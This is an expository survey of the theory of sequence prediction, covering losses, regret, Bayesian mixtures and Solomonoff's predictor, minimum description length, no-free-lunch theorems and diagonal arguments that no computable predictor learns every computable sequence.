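# The limits of sequence prediction: what any forecaster of an unknown environment can and cannot achieve

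## Predictors, environments and how forecasts are scored

Sequence prediction means forecasting the next item in a stream of data from the earlier ones, without knowing what process produces the stream. The data may be daily rainfall, stock prices or the letters of a text. Pierre-Simon Laplace studied an early case, the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases* (2010) traces one branch of the modern theory back to him. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a single predictor that would pick up any pattern a computer program could generate. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, made the proposal rigorous around 1970.

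The proposal for a universal prediction method conflicts with a standard lesson of machine learning. Every learning method depends on assumptions that make it succeed in some circumstances and fail in others, so there should be no universal method, as Sterkenburg (2026) writes in *Solomonoff Induction*. Theorists have since proved both strong guarantees for very general predictors and strict limits on them.

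Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that many other learning problems reduce to sequence prediction. To classify photographs, for example, one can write down a sequence of photographs, each followed by its label, end with an unlabelled photograph, and predict the next item.

### The prediction game

A sequence predictor is a rule that maps every finite string of past symbols to a forecast, which is either a single guess at the next symbol or a probability for each possible next symbol. The symbols come from a finite alphabet such as {0, 1}. In each round, the predictor issues a forecast based on all the symbols so far, and then the next symbol appears. A loss function assigns a number, the loss for that round, to the forecast and the symbol that appeared.

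The environment is whatever generates the sequence. The theory models it as a probability measure μ over infinite sequences, which gives each finite string x the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. The empty string has probability 1, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x), because exactly one of the two continuations must occur. (Solomonoff's theory also uses semimeasures, for which this sum may be less than μ(x).) The probability that the symbol a follows the string x is μ(a|x) = μ(xa)/μ(x).

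Rathmanner and Hutter give two simple examples of environments. A fair coin gives heads probability 1/2 whatever came before. A deck of cards in a fixed order gives probability 1 to a single card, which depends on the cards already dealt. The definition covers both, and everything in between, because it does not require symbols to be independent or their statistics to stay constant over time.

Any such measure also yields a predictor, which forecasts with the measure's conditional probabilities. The informed predictor uses the true measure μ. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls exact knowledge of μ the most prior information a prediction algorithm can have, and no scheme has a smaller expected loss than the one that uses it. Other predictors must use a substitute for μ. In the realizable case, the true environment is among the candidates that the predictor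 considers. In the nonrealizable case it may not be, and the usual aim is to do nearly as well as the best of a set of reference predictors.

### Three losses and one biased coin

The simplest loss is 0 if the guess matches the symbol and 1 if not. Squared error applies to probabilities. If the forecast gives heads probability q, the loss is (1 − q)² when heads comes up and q² when tails does. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the symbol that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is one bit if that probability was 1/2, two bits if it was 1/4, and infinite if it was 0.

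Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, independently on each toss. The table gives the expected loss per toss for several fixed forecasts, where the guess is the side to which the forecast gives the higher probability.

| Probability forecast for heads | Wrong guesses | Squared error | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | depends on how ties are broken | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 30% | 0.22 | 0.91 |
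| 0.7 (informed predictor) | 30% | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| 1.0 | 30% | 0.30 | infinite |

The informed predictor has the lowest value in each column, but none of its values is zero. It always guesses heads and is wrong on 30% of tosses. Guessing heads at random on 70% of tosses, to match the coin, would raise the error rate to 42%. Its log loss per toss is the entropy of the coin, −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3, or about 0.88 bits. Over a thousand tosses it will make about 300 wrong guesses and incur a log loss of about 881 bits, and further study of the coin cannot reduce either figure. Even a perfect predictor that knows the true distribution generally makes infinitely many errors, as Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. A limit on learning therefore has to concern the loss beyond what the informed predictor incurs.

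The three losses measure the excess differently. The expected squared error of a forecast q is 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², the floor plus the squared distance from the true probability. Many theorems about squared error, including one that Solomonoff published in 1978, use only the second term, which is zero for the informed predictor. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally far from 0.7 and so have the same expected squared error, but the overconfident 0.9 has a higher expected log loss than the ignorant 0.5.

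Counting wrong guesses is the coarsest way to score a forecaster, since forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 all lead to the same guess. In Leike's coin example, the true probability is 1/3 and the predictor believes it is 1/4. Both are below 1/2, so the predictor always guesses as well as one that knows the true probability, even though its beliefs never become accurate.

Accurate probabilities matter when some errors are worse than others. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a patient with a 10% chance of cancer, where missing a cancer has a loss of 1 and needless treatment has a loss of 0.01. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for predicting cancer and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for predicting no cancer (they print 0.01 by mistake, but the decision is the same). Predicting cancer is therefore better even though it is the less likely outcome, and a predictor that knew only which outcome was more likely would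 choose badly.

### Regret

Regret is a predictor's total loss minus the total loss of a chosen comparison predictor on the same sequence. When the comparison is the informed predictor, the unavoidable loss cancels and only the avoidable loss remains. Someone who always forecasts 0.5 for the biased coin has an expected regret of about 0.12 bits per toss, or 119 bits after a thousand tosses. Theorists call this linear regret because it grows in proportion to the number of tosses, n. The forecaster's expected loss per toss never gets closer to the informed predictor's. Regret that grows more slowly than n is sublinear, and the average regret per round then goes to zero.

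Log loss has a convenient property here. The probability of a whole string is the product of the conditional probabilities of its symbols, so the round-by-round losses add up to −log ρ(x) for a predictor based on the measure ρ. Its regret against a predictor based on ν is therefore

log ( ν(x) / ρ(x) ).

If ρ gives every string at least a thousandth of the probability that ν gives it, the regret is at most log 1000, about 10 bits, however long the sequence runs. The guarantees for Bayesian mixtures, which are weighted averages of candidate environments, start from this observation.

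Predictors can be compared on each individual sequence or on average over sequences. Sterkenburg defines regret on individual sequences. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) instead assumes that a measure generates the data, and studies the difference between two predictors' expected losses up to time n, divided by n, as n grows. A bound that holds on every sequence is stronger, because it also covers sequences that the environment would almost never produce.

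### Computable functions and Kolmogorov complexity

The most general predictors consider every environment that a computer could simulate. A function is computable if some program always halts with the answer or, for real numbers such as probabilities, with an approximation to any requested precision. The Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, gives "program" an exact meaning. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine, given an encoding of that machine as input, much as an ordinary computer runs software.

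Two facts about programs recur throughout the theory. First, every program is a finite string, so one can number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Infinite sequences are too numerous to list this way, so almost all of them have no program that generates them. Second, some programs run forever without giving an answer, and there is no general method for telling in advance which ones will.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts on a fixed universal machine. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a number made of one thousand 9s with a random number of a thousand digits. A loop of a few characters prints the first. The shortest program for the second very probably has to contain the digits themselves, which take about 3,300 bits.

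Most strings, like the random one, have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ binary strings of length n but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. No program can compute K for every string. A search for the shortest description of x can't rule out short programs that are still running, since they might yet print x.

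K also applies to environments, where K(μ) is roughly the length of the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities. An environment can be much simpler than the data it produces. A very short program computes the probabilities of the 0.7 coin, but a typical record of a thousand tosses takes about 881 bits to describe, which is also the informed predictor's total log loss.

A string's complexity depends on the reference machine, the universal machine used to measure program length. The invariance theorem bounds this dependence. Suppose machine U can run any program written for machine V when the program is preceded by an interpreter of c bits. Then the complexity of every string on U is at most its complexity on V plus c. Because c is the same for all strings, the difference in complexity per symbol between two fixed machines tends to zero as strings get longer.

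The theorem is much weaker for a single string. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any string, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1, because a designer can build the string into the machine. They regard such machines as pathological and consider only "natural" ones, while conceding that no rigorous definition of natural exists. Sterkenburg takes the problem more seriously and stresses that the complexities two machines assign to a given sequence may differ by any amount. The constant matters little in a theorem about growth with n, but it matters a good deal for a claim about the first few hundred forecasts.

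### Two meanings of "universal"

Sterkenburg separates two properties that authors have in mind when they call a predictor universal. The first is reliability, which means that the forecasts converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities in every environment of some class. For Solomonoff, that class contains all computable measures. The guarantee therefore covers data generated by computable processes, but the statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that nature, as far as he knew, was not subject to the computability restrictions that bind statisticians.

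The second property is optimality, which means doing nearly as well as every rival predictor in some pool, usually with small regret on every sequence. Optimality restricts the methods being compared but not the environment. Sterkenburg compares the idea to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which holds that induction may fail but will succeed if any method can. The guarantee is only relative, so if every rival forecasts badly, an optimal predictor may do so too.

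Sterkenburg reports that no predictor can converge on every individual sequence on which some rival converges. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) considers a related aim in terms of expected loss accumulated over time: the predictor's error should go to zero whenever the error of at least one predictor in a given set does. A mixture achieves the best possible performance on this second aim. The results differ because the two aims use different measures of convergence.

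### In the limit, in total, or at a given time

On the sequence 1, 1, 1, and so on, Laplace's rule forecasts another 1 with probability (t + 1)/(t + 2) after t ones. Its total log loss after n rounds is log(n + 1), which is about 20 bits after a million rounds. A second predictor, similar to an example of Leike's, gives probability 1/2 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and forecasts 1 with certainty in all other rounds. Its total loss after a million rounds is also 20 bits. The average loss per round goes to zero for both predictors, but only the first converges, because the second returns to probability 1/2 infinitely often.

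Convergence in the limit is also a weak guarantee, because it sets no deadline. A predictor may make more errors before converging than anyone could observe in a lifetime. A finite bound on total loss above the floor is stronger, and Hutter shows how to derive from it a limit on the number of rounds with large errors. If the expected squared errors sum to at most 7 over the whole infinite sequence, then with probability at least 90% the forecast is off by more than 0.1 in no more than 7,000 rounds. Those rounds may fall anywhere in the sequence, including very late.

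*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* bounds the errors still to come after some data have been seen, using the complexity of the environment given those observations. In an example from Rathmanner and Hutter, an environment shows the same picture repeatedly, and the picture takes about a million bits to describe. The bound on total errors is then on the order of a million. After the picture has been shown once, describing the rest of the environment takes little more than an instruction to copy it, so the bound on future errors becomes very small.

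A bound on the error at a given time, such as round 500, is the hardest to obtain in general environments. The known limits on predictors differ in which of these guarantees they rule out. According to Sterkenburg's version of Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument, no computable predictor can even converge on every computable sequence. Solomonoff's predictor is not computable, and Hutter describes its total and future bounds as strong and only its bounds at individual times as weak.

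## What a weighted average of all candidate environments guarantees

A forecaster who does not know the environment can list the candidate environments and average their forecasts, giving more weight to those that have forecast well. This average is called the Bayesian mixture, and most positive results about general prediction depend on it.

### Building the mixture

Start with a finite or countable list of candidate environments, and give each candidate ν a positive weight w(ν), so that the weights sum to at most 1. The mixture assigns to each string x the probability

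ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x),

where the sum runs over all candidates. Its forecasts are its conditional probabilities ξ(a|x). Bayesians read w(ν) as the degree of belief, before any data, that ν is the true environment. The mathematics works for any positive weights, whatever they mean.

Sterkenburg also describes the mixture as a pool of predictors with changing weights. In each round, the mixture averages the candidates' forecasts using their current weights. After the symbol appears, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave the symbol, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. A candidate that gave the symbol probability zero has weight zero from then on.

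Suppose the list contains three coins, which land heads with probability 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and each starts with weight 1/3. The first forecast for heads is 0.5. After one head, the weights become 0.20, 0.33 and 0.47, and the forecast rises to 0.55. After ten tosses with seven heads, the weights are 0.02, 0.30 and 0.68, and the forecast is 0.63. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the 0.7 coin has more than 99.9% of the weight.

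### The price of each candidate

Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) ν(x).

This property is dominance. The log-loss regret of ξ against ν is log(ν(x)/ξ(x)), so dominance gives

regret ≤ log(1/w(ν)).

The proof does not depend on where the data come from, so the bound holds for every sequence of any length. In the example, the mixture's loss exceeds that of any of the three coins by at most log 3, or about 1.6 bits, whether there are ten tosses or ten million. This is true even if the data come from a fourth coin or from something other than a coin. With a thousand equally weighted candidates the regret is at most 10 bits, and with a million it is at most 20, because doubling the number of candidates adds one bit to the bound.

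An infinite list of candidates can't have equal weights. Hutter uses w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), which makes the penalty for a candidate, log₂(1/w(ν)), equal to its Kolmogorov complexity K(ν) in bits. These weights sum to at most 1 under the standard convention that no valid program is the beginning of another. If the list covers every environment that a computer could simulate, the weighted average is essentially Solomonoff's predictor, which no program can compute.

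Hutter argues that no other reasonable choice of weights does much better. Suppose a short program computes some other weights w′. A standard code can then describe each environment ν in about log(1/w′(ν)) bits, plus the length of that program. K(ν), the length of the shortest description of ν, cannot exceed this total. The penalty under w′, log(1/w′(ν)), is therefore lower than K(ν) by at most a constant. Weights that favour one particular complex environment would need a long program to compute them.

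### From log loss to other losses

The remaining bounds in this part need the realizable case, in which the true environment μ is on the list. The mixture's expected log-loss regret against the informed predictor is then at most log(1/w(μ)), and it is also a sum over rounds. In each round, the expected excess given the past x is the relative entropy

Σ μ(a|x) log( μ(a|x)/ξ(a|x) ),

summed over the possible next symbols a. Relative entropy is never negative. With natural logarithms, it is also at least as large as the squared distance between the two forecasts, summed over the symbols. For the 0.7 coin and a forecast of 0.5, for example, the relative entropy is 0.082 and the summed squared distance is 2 × 0.2² = 0.080. Adding up the rounds shows that

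total expected squared error ≤ ln(1/w(μ)) = K(μ) ln 2,

where the last step uses the weights 2^(−K(μ)). Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, gives this derivation for any finite alphabet. Solomonoff's 1978 theorem is the binary case. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, writes it as ½ K(μ) ln 2, because he counts the squared error for only one of the two symbols. For Solomonoff's predictor the bound holds up to a constant that depends on the reference machine.

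If the environment has a complexity of 100 bits, the errors sum to at most about 69 over the infinite sequence. Each round in which a binary forecast is off by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.02 to the sum, so the expected number of such rounds is below 3,500.

A single mixture can converge to the truth in every environment on the list because, as Hutter explains, different environments produce different typical sequences. The 0.3 coin would almost never produce a long record typical of the 0.7 coin, so the data move the mixture towards the right forecasts.

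Accurate probabilities do not guarantee few wrong guesses. In one case Hutter considers, the informed predictor errs in round n with probability about 1/n² and another predictor errs with probability about 1/n. The squared differences between these probabilities have a finite sum, as Solomonoff's bound requires. Yet the expected number of errors is finite for the informed predictor and infinite for the other.

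Hutter ruled this out for mixtures with separate bounds. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, considers any loss between 0 and 1 and a predictor that always takes the action with the lowest expected loss under ξ. Let L be the informed predictor's total expected loss and let D = ln(1/w(μ)). The mixture's excess loss is then at most

2D + 2√(LD).

If L is finite, the mixture's loss is finite too. If L grows without limit, the mixture's excess loss over L grows no faster than √L, so the ratio of the mixture's loss to L tends to 1.

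For the mixture of three coins and data from the 0.7 coin, this formula allows about 38 wrong guesses in a thousand tosses beyond the unavoidable 300. In a million tosses, it allows about 1,150 beyond the unavoidable 300,000. The true excess is much smaller. Leike proves that if the true probability of each symbol is always at least ε away from 1/2, the expected number of extra errors is at most D/ε. For this coin, the bound is 1.1/0.2, or between five and six extra errors, however many times it is tossed. The excess can grow like √L only when the odds are close to even, where guessing the less likely symbol raises the chance of an error only slightly.

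These bounds hold on average over the sequences that μ produces. The log-loss bound also holds on each individual sequence, but comparable guarantees for wrong guesses on arbitrary sequences require other methods.

### A sequence with a 100-bit program

The bound on wrong guesses is easiest to see when the environment is deterministic. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the infinite sequence, and the mixture gives that program a weight of 2^(−100). The program assigns probability 1 to every initial part of its sequence, so by dominance the mixture assigns a probability of at least 2^(−100) to the symbols seen so far, no matter how many there are.

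The predictor always guesses the symbol with the highest probability. If the guess is wrong, the symbol that occurred had a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability it assigns to the string seen so far falls by at least half. That probability starts at 1 or less and never drops below 2^(−100), so it can halve at most 100 times, and the predictor makes at most 100 errors on the infinite sequence. Leike gives this argument for any dominated deterministic environment, and it holds for an alphabet of any size.

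The same program may need an interpreter of c bits on a different reference machine, which raises the limit to 100 + c. The limit may also be higher than necessary, because a shorter program could print the same sequence. Leike notes that no algorithm can find the best bound of this kind, since Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable.

In general, no method can guarantee far fewer errors. There are 2^100 sequences that begin with an arbitrary block of 100 bits and continue with zeros forever. Whatever rule a predictor uses, its first 100 guesses are all wrong on one of these sequences. Hutter notes that a combinatorial argument of this kind shows that log |M| errors are unavoidable for some lists of |M| candidates. This number of errors is close to his upper bound.

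### When the errors fall

There are at most 100 errors, but they can come arbitrarily late. For example, a sequence might start with 10^100 zeros and then continue with ones forever. A program for this sequence is only slightly longer (say, 30 bits) than one that prints zeros forever, because 10^100 has a short description despite its size.

Both programs predict the first N symbols perfectly, so the ratio of their weights stays at 2^30 to 1 throughout. In the next round, the mixture forecasts another zero with near certainty, is wrong, and incurs roughly 30 bits of log loss. An observer would have had no warning of this error, even after watching 10^100 correct forecasts. The loss is still consistent with the bound on total loss, which is only a few dozen bits.

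Hutter shows that after a run of n identical symbols, Solomonoff's predictor gives a different symbol a probability of 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. For most n this is no more than about 1/n, but it is higher when n has a short description. In Hutter's example, the predictor gives a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 2^20 than on a day whose number is about as large but has no short description. He partly defends this behaviour by noting that programmers expected software failures on 1 January 2000, but he admits that nothing exceptional happens on most simple dates.

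Leike therefore describes the convergence as both fast and slow. The total number of errors is small, but no computable rate of decrease bounds the error in all later rounds, because the probability of a surprise repeatedly exceeds any such rate at rounds with very short descriptions.

### Agreement about the whole future

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that a mixture's predictions can become accurate for all events in the infinite future, such as "heads will make up 70% of tosses in the long run", as well as for the next symbol. Suppose every event with probability zero under ξ also has probability zero under μ. Then, with μ-probability 1, the largest difference between the probabilities that ξ and μ assign to any future event, given the symbols seen so far, tends to zero. Theorists call this strong merging.

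The realizable case satisfies the condition, because dominance gives μ(A) ≤ ξ(A)/w(μ) = 0 for any event A with ξ(A) = 0. Dominance also suggests why merging occurs. As the string x grows, the ratio ξ(x)/μ(x) converges with μ-probability 1, and dominance keeps the limit at or above w(μ). Once the ratio has nearly stopped changing, ξ and μ must give nearly the same probability to the continuation that occurs. The theorem does not bound how long merging takes.

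Hutter's discussion of black ravens illustrates what happens when the condition fails. Laplace's rule treats ravens as independent draws with an unknown share of black ones, and spreads the prior evenly over all shares from 0 to 1. After n black ravens, the probability that the next k are all black is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), which tends to zero as k grows. A forecaster using this rule becomes nearly certain that the next raven will be black but still gives "all ravens are black" a probability of zero. Hutter shows that if half of the prior goes to that hypothesis instead, its probability after n black ravens is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 99% after a hundred.

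Repairing the prior in this way cannot work for every coin at once. For each bias θ, the event "the long-run share of heads is θ" has probability 1 under the coin with that bias. A predictor that merged strongly with every coin would have to give each of these events positive probability. But there are uncountably many of them and no two can occur together, so their probabilities would add up to more than 1.

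Leike describes a milder failure of Solomonoff's predictor. If a coin's bias is an incomputable number, the predictor does not merge strongly with the coin's true distribution. Its forecasts of the next toss still become accurate, except in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero, because there are computable biases arbitrarily close to the true one.

### The price of learning a parameter

When a family of environments has a continuous parameter, such as the bias of a coin, a countable list can't include all its members. Statisticians spread the prior as a density over the parameter and replace the sum with an integral. Any single coin then has weight zero, so the bound log(1/w) is infinite. But n tosses determine the bias only to within about 1/√n, and all coins within that distance of the true one predict the data nearly as well. Their combined prior weight is proportional to 1/√n, so the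 regret is about ½ log n bits plus a constant. With k parameters it is about (k/2) log n. Hutter gives the bound for general smooth families, including Markov chains that depend on a fixed number of past symbols.

In 1984, Jorma Rissanen proved that this extra loss is essentially unavoidable. His result covers any predictor and any suitably smooth family with k parameters. For any small ε > 0 and all parameter values outside a set of zero volume, the predictor's expected log-loss regret against the informed predictor is at least (1 − ε)(k/2) log n bits once n is large enough.

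That exception makes Rissanen's theorem consistent with the constant bound for countable lists. A mixture can give positive weight to every computable bias, including 0.7, and for each of these coins its regret stays below a constant. There are only countably many computable biases, so they have zero volume. A typical bias has no short description, so the predictor has to learn its leading binary digits from the tosses, and about ½ log n of those digits matter after n tosses.

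The Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator comes close to the lower bound with a simple formula. After h heads in n tosses, its forecast for heads is (h + ½)/(n + 1), whereas Laplace's rule gives (h + 1)/(n + 2). It is a mixture over all coin biases, with a prior that favours values near 0 and 1. On every sequence, its total log loss is at most ½ log n + 1 bits above that of the best fixed coin chosen in hindsight. For a thousand tosses, this bound is about 6 bits, compared with 5 bits from Rissanen's leading term. The table gives the regret of both rules.

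| Record of 1,000 tosses | Laplace's rule (bits) | Krichevsky-Trofimov (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 heads | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 700 heads | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 heads | 10.0 | 5.8 |

Laplace's rule does slightly better on balanced records and much worse on extreme ones. Its values below 5 do not contradict Rissanen's theorem, which concerns growth with n and leaves out constants. For the 0.7 coin, not knowing the bias adds around 5 bits to the unavoidable 881.

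Predictors incur more regret on richer families of environments. Information theorists measure this by the redundancy, which is the expected log-loss regret of the best possible predictor in the worst environment of the family. *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (Han, Jiang and Wu, 2024) studies renewal processes, in which the gaps between events, such as the days between a driver's accidents, are independent draws from an unknown distribution. No finite set of parameters describes every such distribution, and the redundancy over n symbols grows like √n. The regret per symbol still goes to zero, but at a rate of 1/√n instead of (log n)/n.

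Han and colleagues also turn a bound on total excess log loss into one for the next symbol when the source's statistics do not change over time. Their predictor averages the forecasts made from the last symbol alone, from the last two, and so on up to the last n. Its expected excess log loss on the next symbol is at most the redundancy divided by n, plus a term for the influence of the distant past. With such a source, a surprise cannot be confined to one fixed time, as it is in the sequence with 10^100 zeros.

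### Choosing one model instead of averaging

A common alternative to mixing is to select a single candidate and forecast with it. The minimum description length principle selects the candidate that minimizes log(1/w(ν)) + log(1/ν(x)), the number of bits needed to describe the candidate and then use it to describe the data. Poland and Hutter (2004), in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, point out that training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting is, in the abstract, a search of this type.

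Selecting a single environment instead of averaging over all of them also provably gives predictions that converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 in the realizable case, but the proven bounds on total squared error are exponentially larger than the mixture's. For one version of the selection method, the bound is 1/w(μ) + ln(1/w(μ)), compared with ln(1/w(μ)) for the mixture. For a 100-bit environment, these bounds are about 10^30 and 69.

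One example shows that the large bound can be accurate. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted candidates. The true environment produces ones forever. Each of the other 999 produces ones up to a different point and zeros from then on, so in each of the first 999 rounds exactly one surviving candidate predicts a zero. The predictor compares the shortest description of the data followed by a zero with the shortest description of the data followed by a one. In those rounds the two have the same length, so it forecasts 1/2 each time. Its total squared error is about 500 and its log loss is 999 bits.

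The mixture takes account of how many candidates agree. It gives a zero a probability of 1/1000 in the first round, rising to 1/2 by round 999 as other candidates drop out. Its total squared error is about 1.3 and its log loss is 10 bits. Following only the candidate with the most weight can give a worse result. If candidates that switch earlier have slightly more weight, the selected candidate is always the one about to fail. Each of the 999 wrong guesses then eliminates just one candidate, whereas a wrong guess by the mixture eliminates at least half of the remaining weight.

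The gap between selection and mixing is often much smaller in settings closer to practice. Poland and Hutter report that the two behave similarly for smooth parametric families with independent data and a reasonable prior, with an error that grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds.

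## Why no computable predictor learns every computable sequence

A Bayesian mixture learns the environments on its list. Ideally the list would be complete, but treating all possible sequences alike, the simplest way to complete it, makes learning impossible.

### Every predictor is right half the time

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who guesses each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last. If every history has probability 1/8, every rule has an expected error rate of 1/2.

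Across all binary sequences of length n, a rule that extends past patterns has the same distribution of errors as a rule that always bets against them. For any given predictor, each pattern of right and wrong guesses comes from exactly one sequence, because the guess and whether it was right together determine the symbol in each round. The number of sequences on which the predictor makes k errors is therefore the number of ways to place k errors in n rounds, which is the same for all predictors.

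The equality holds for the number of wrong guesses but not for every loss. Averaged over all binary sequences, a forecast of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.41, while a forecast of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25. The forecaster with the lowest average squared error gives 1/2 in every round, so it never learns anything.

David Wolpert published the best-known no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s. They concern classification, where a learner sees some labelled objects and has to label the rest. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version in which every way of labelling a finite set of objects is equally probable. With m possible labels, every learner then mislabels, on average, a fraction (m − 1)/m of the remaining objects, or half of them when there are two labels.

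Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In his view, cross-validation, the common practice of testing several methods on data held back from training and keeping the best one, has no more formal justification than keeping the worst one. His later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), expresses how an algorithm's performance depends on the world as an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry for every possible target function. One vector describes the algorithm and the other gives the probability of each target, so an algorithm does well only if the two vectors align.

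### The assumption behind the average

Giving all sequences equal weight is itself a strong assumption. It gives each binary string of length n the probability 2⁻ⁿ, as a fair coin does, so the next symbol is 1 with probability 1/2 whatever came before. Even the informed predictor is then right only half the time, and for sequences the no-free-lunch theorem amounts to this fact.

Lattimore and Hutter illustrate how odd the uniform assumption is as a description of the world. Even if the sky has been blue for the last thousand years, the assumption makes green as likely as blue tomorrow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a similar point by Gerhard Schurz, that the uniform measure gives probability 1 to the set of incomputable sequences. Anyone who adopts it is therefore certain in advance that no program generates the data.

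Wolpert anticipated the objection to assuming a uniform distribution over problems. He accepted that some other distribution would favour algorithm A over algorithm B, but argued that just as many distributions would favour B. On his view, the uniform distribution is the average case, and users of an algorithm must show that the real distribution suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that counting distributions assumes uniformity again, this time over the distributions themselves, and that this assumption needs the same defence. They also see little reason to suppose that any objective distribution generates learning problems. Their reply defeats the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, but gives no reason to expect patterns in the data.

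Some algorithms do better than others when Lattimore and Hutter replace the uniform distribution with a version of Solomonoff's, which favours simplicity. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of all but k objects in a very large set, and every label was 1. The prior probability of the rule "everything is 1" stays above some fixed positive number however large the set grows. The prior probabilities of the competing rules, which make an exception for some of the k unseen objects, shrink towards zero. Guessing 1 therefore brings the learner's expected error below 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter call the result extremely weak, since the advantage may be tiny. They add that a non-uniform distribution does not always help, because some are symmetric enough to keep all algorithms equal.

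*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the advantage is large in practice. The vast majority of strings are nearly incompressible, but such strings are extremely uncommon among the data that people want to learn from, and a preference for low complexity is enough to learn from low-complexity data. This is an empirical claim about which problems arise. Wolpert would not have disputed it, since he wrote that a non-uniform distribution explains why some algorithms do better in the real world, but he denied that anyone could establish it by reasoning alone.

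Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker theorem that doesn't rely on an average. For every learner that draws conclusions from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. For computable predictors, a simple construction proves this.

### Reversing the predictor's guesses

For any computable predictor that guesses the next symbol, we can construct an infinite sequence that it gets wrong at every symbol. The first symbol is the opposite of the predictor's guess when it is run on the empty string. Each later symbol is the opposite of its guess when it is run on the symbols so far. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after a similar proof by Georg Cantor.

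The table shows the first eight rounds for a predictor that guesses the most common symbol so far, or 0 in a tie.

| Round | Symbols so far | Guess | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1010 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 10101 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 101010 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1010101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence alternates between 0 and 1. A predictor that starts with 0 and then always guesses the opposite of the last symbol makes only one error on it. But reversing this alternating predictor's guesses gives 1, 1, 1, ..., which it gets wrong in every round. The majority predictor makes only one error on that sequence.

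The predictor's program determines the whole sequence in advance, so no opponent has to watch the predictor's guesses. The sequence is also computable, because the predictor always halts with a guess and a program can then reverse that guess to get the next term.

Shane Legg stated the result in terms of complexity. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, sets a lenient standard for learning a sequence, which is that all guesses are right from some round on, however late that round comes. His Lemma 3.3 shows that every computable predictor p fails even this standard, and fails in every round, on some computable sequence ω with

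K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c.

The inequality holds because we can turn the shortest program for p into a program for the sequence by adding a loop that feeds it the symbols so far, reverses its guess and prints the result. The loop has the same length for every predictor, so the constant c does not depend on p. A predictor with a program of ten million bits therefore fails on a sequence that needs at most ten million bits plus the length of a short loop. So a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must have at least roughly that complexity.

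One can always modify a predictor to learn a particular sequence it fails on. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, describes a way to add a whole list of sequences at once. The new predictor switches between two methods after each wrong guess: the old predictor, and a method that follows the first sequence on the list that agrees with the data. If either method eventually stops making mistakes on a sequence, so does the new predictor, because further switching would bring it back to that method, which would never be wrong again. The new predictor therefore learns everything the old one did and every sequence on the list. It is still a program, however, so reversing each of its guesses gives another computable sequence that it cannot learn.

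### Putnam's argument against Carnap

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to build an inductive logic, a formal method for determining how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument as a conflict between two demands. An adequate method should eventually detect every computable pattern, or it would miss one that a possible human practice could find. It should also be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it. Putnam proved that no method meets both demands.

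Sterkenburg's short version of the proof also covers methods that, like Carnap's, produce probabilities instead of guesses. In each round, let the next symbol be one to which the method gives a probability of at most 1/2. The method's forecasts then never converge to the true symbols, and its log loss is at least one bit per round. Another computable predictor, which runs the program for the sequence, has no loss. After n rounds, the method's regret against that predictor is at least n bits, whereas a mixture's regret against any candidate on its list stays below a constant.

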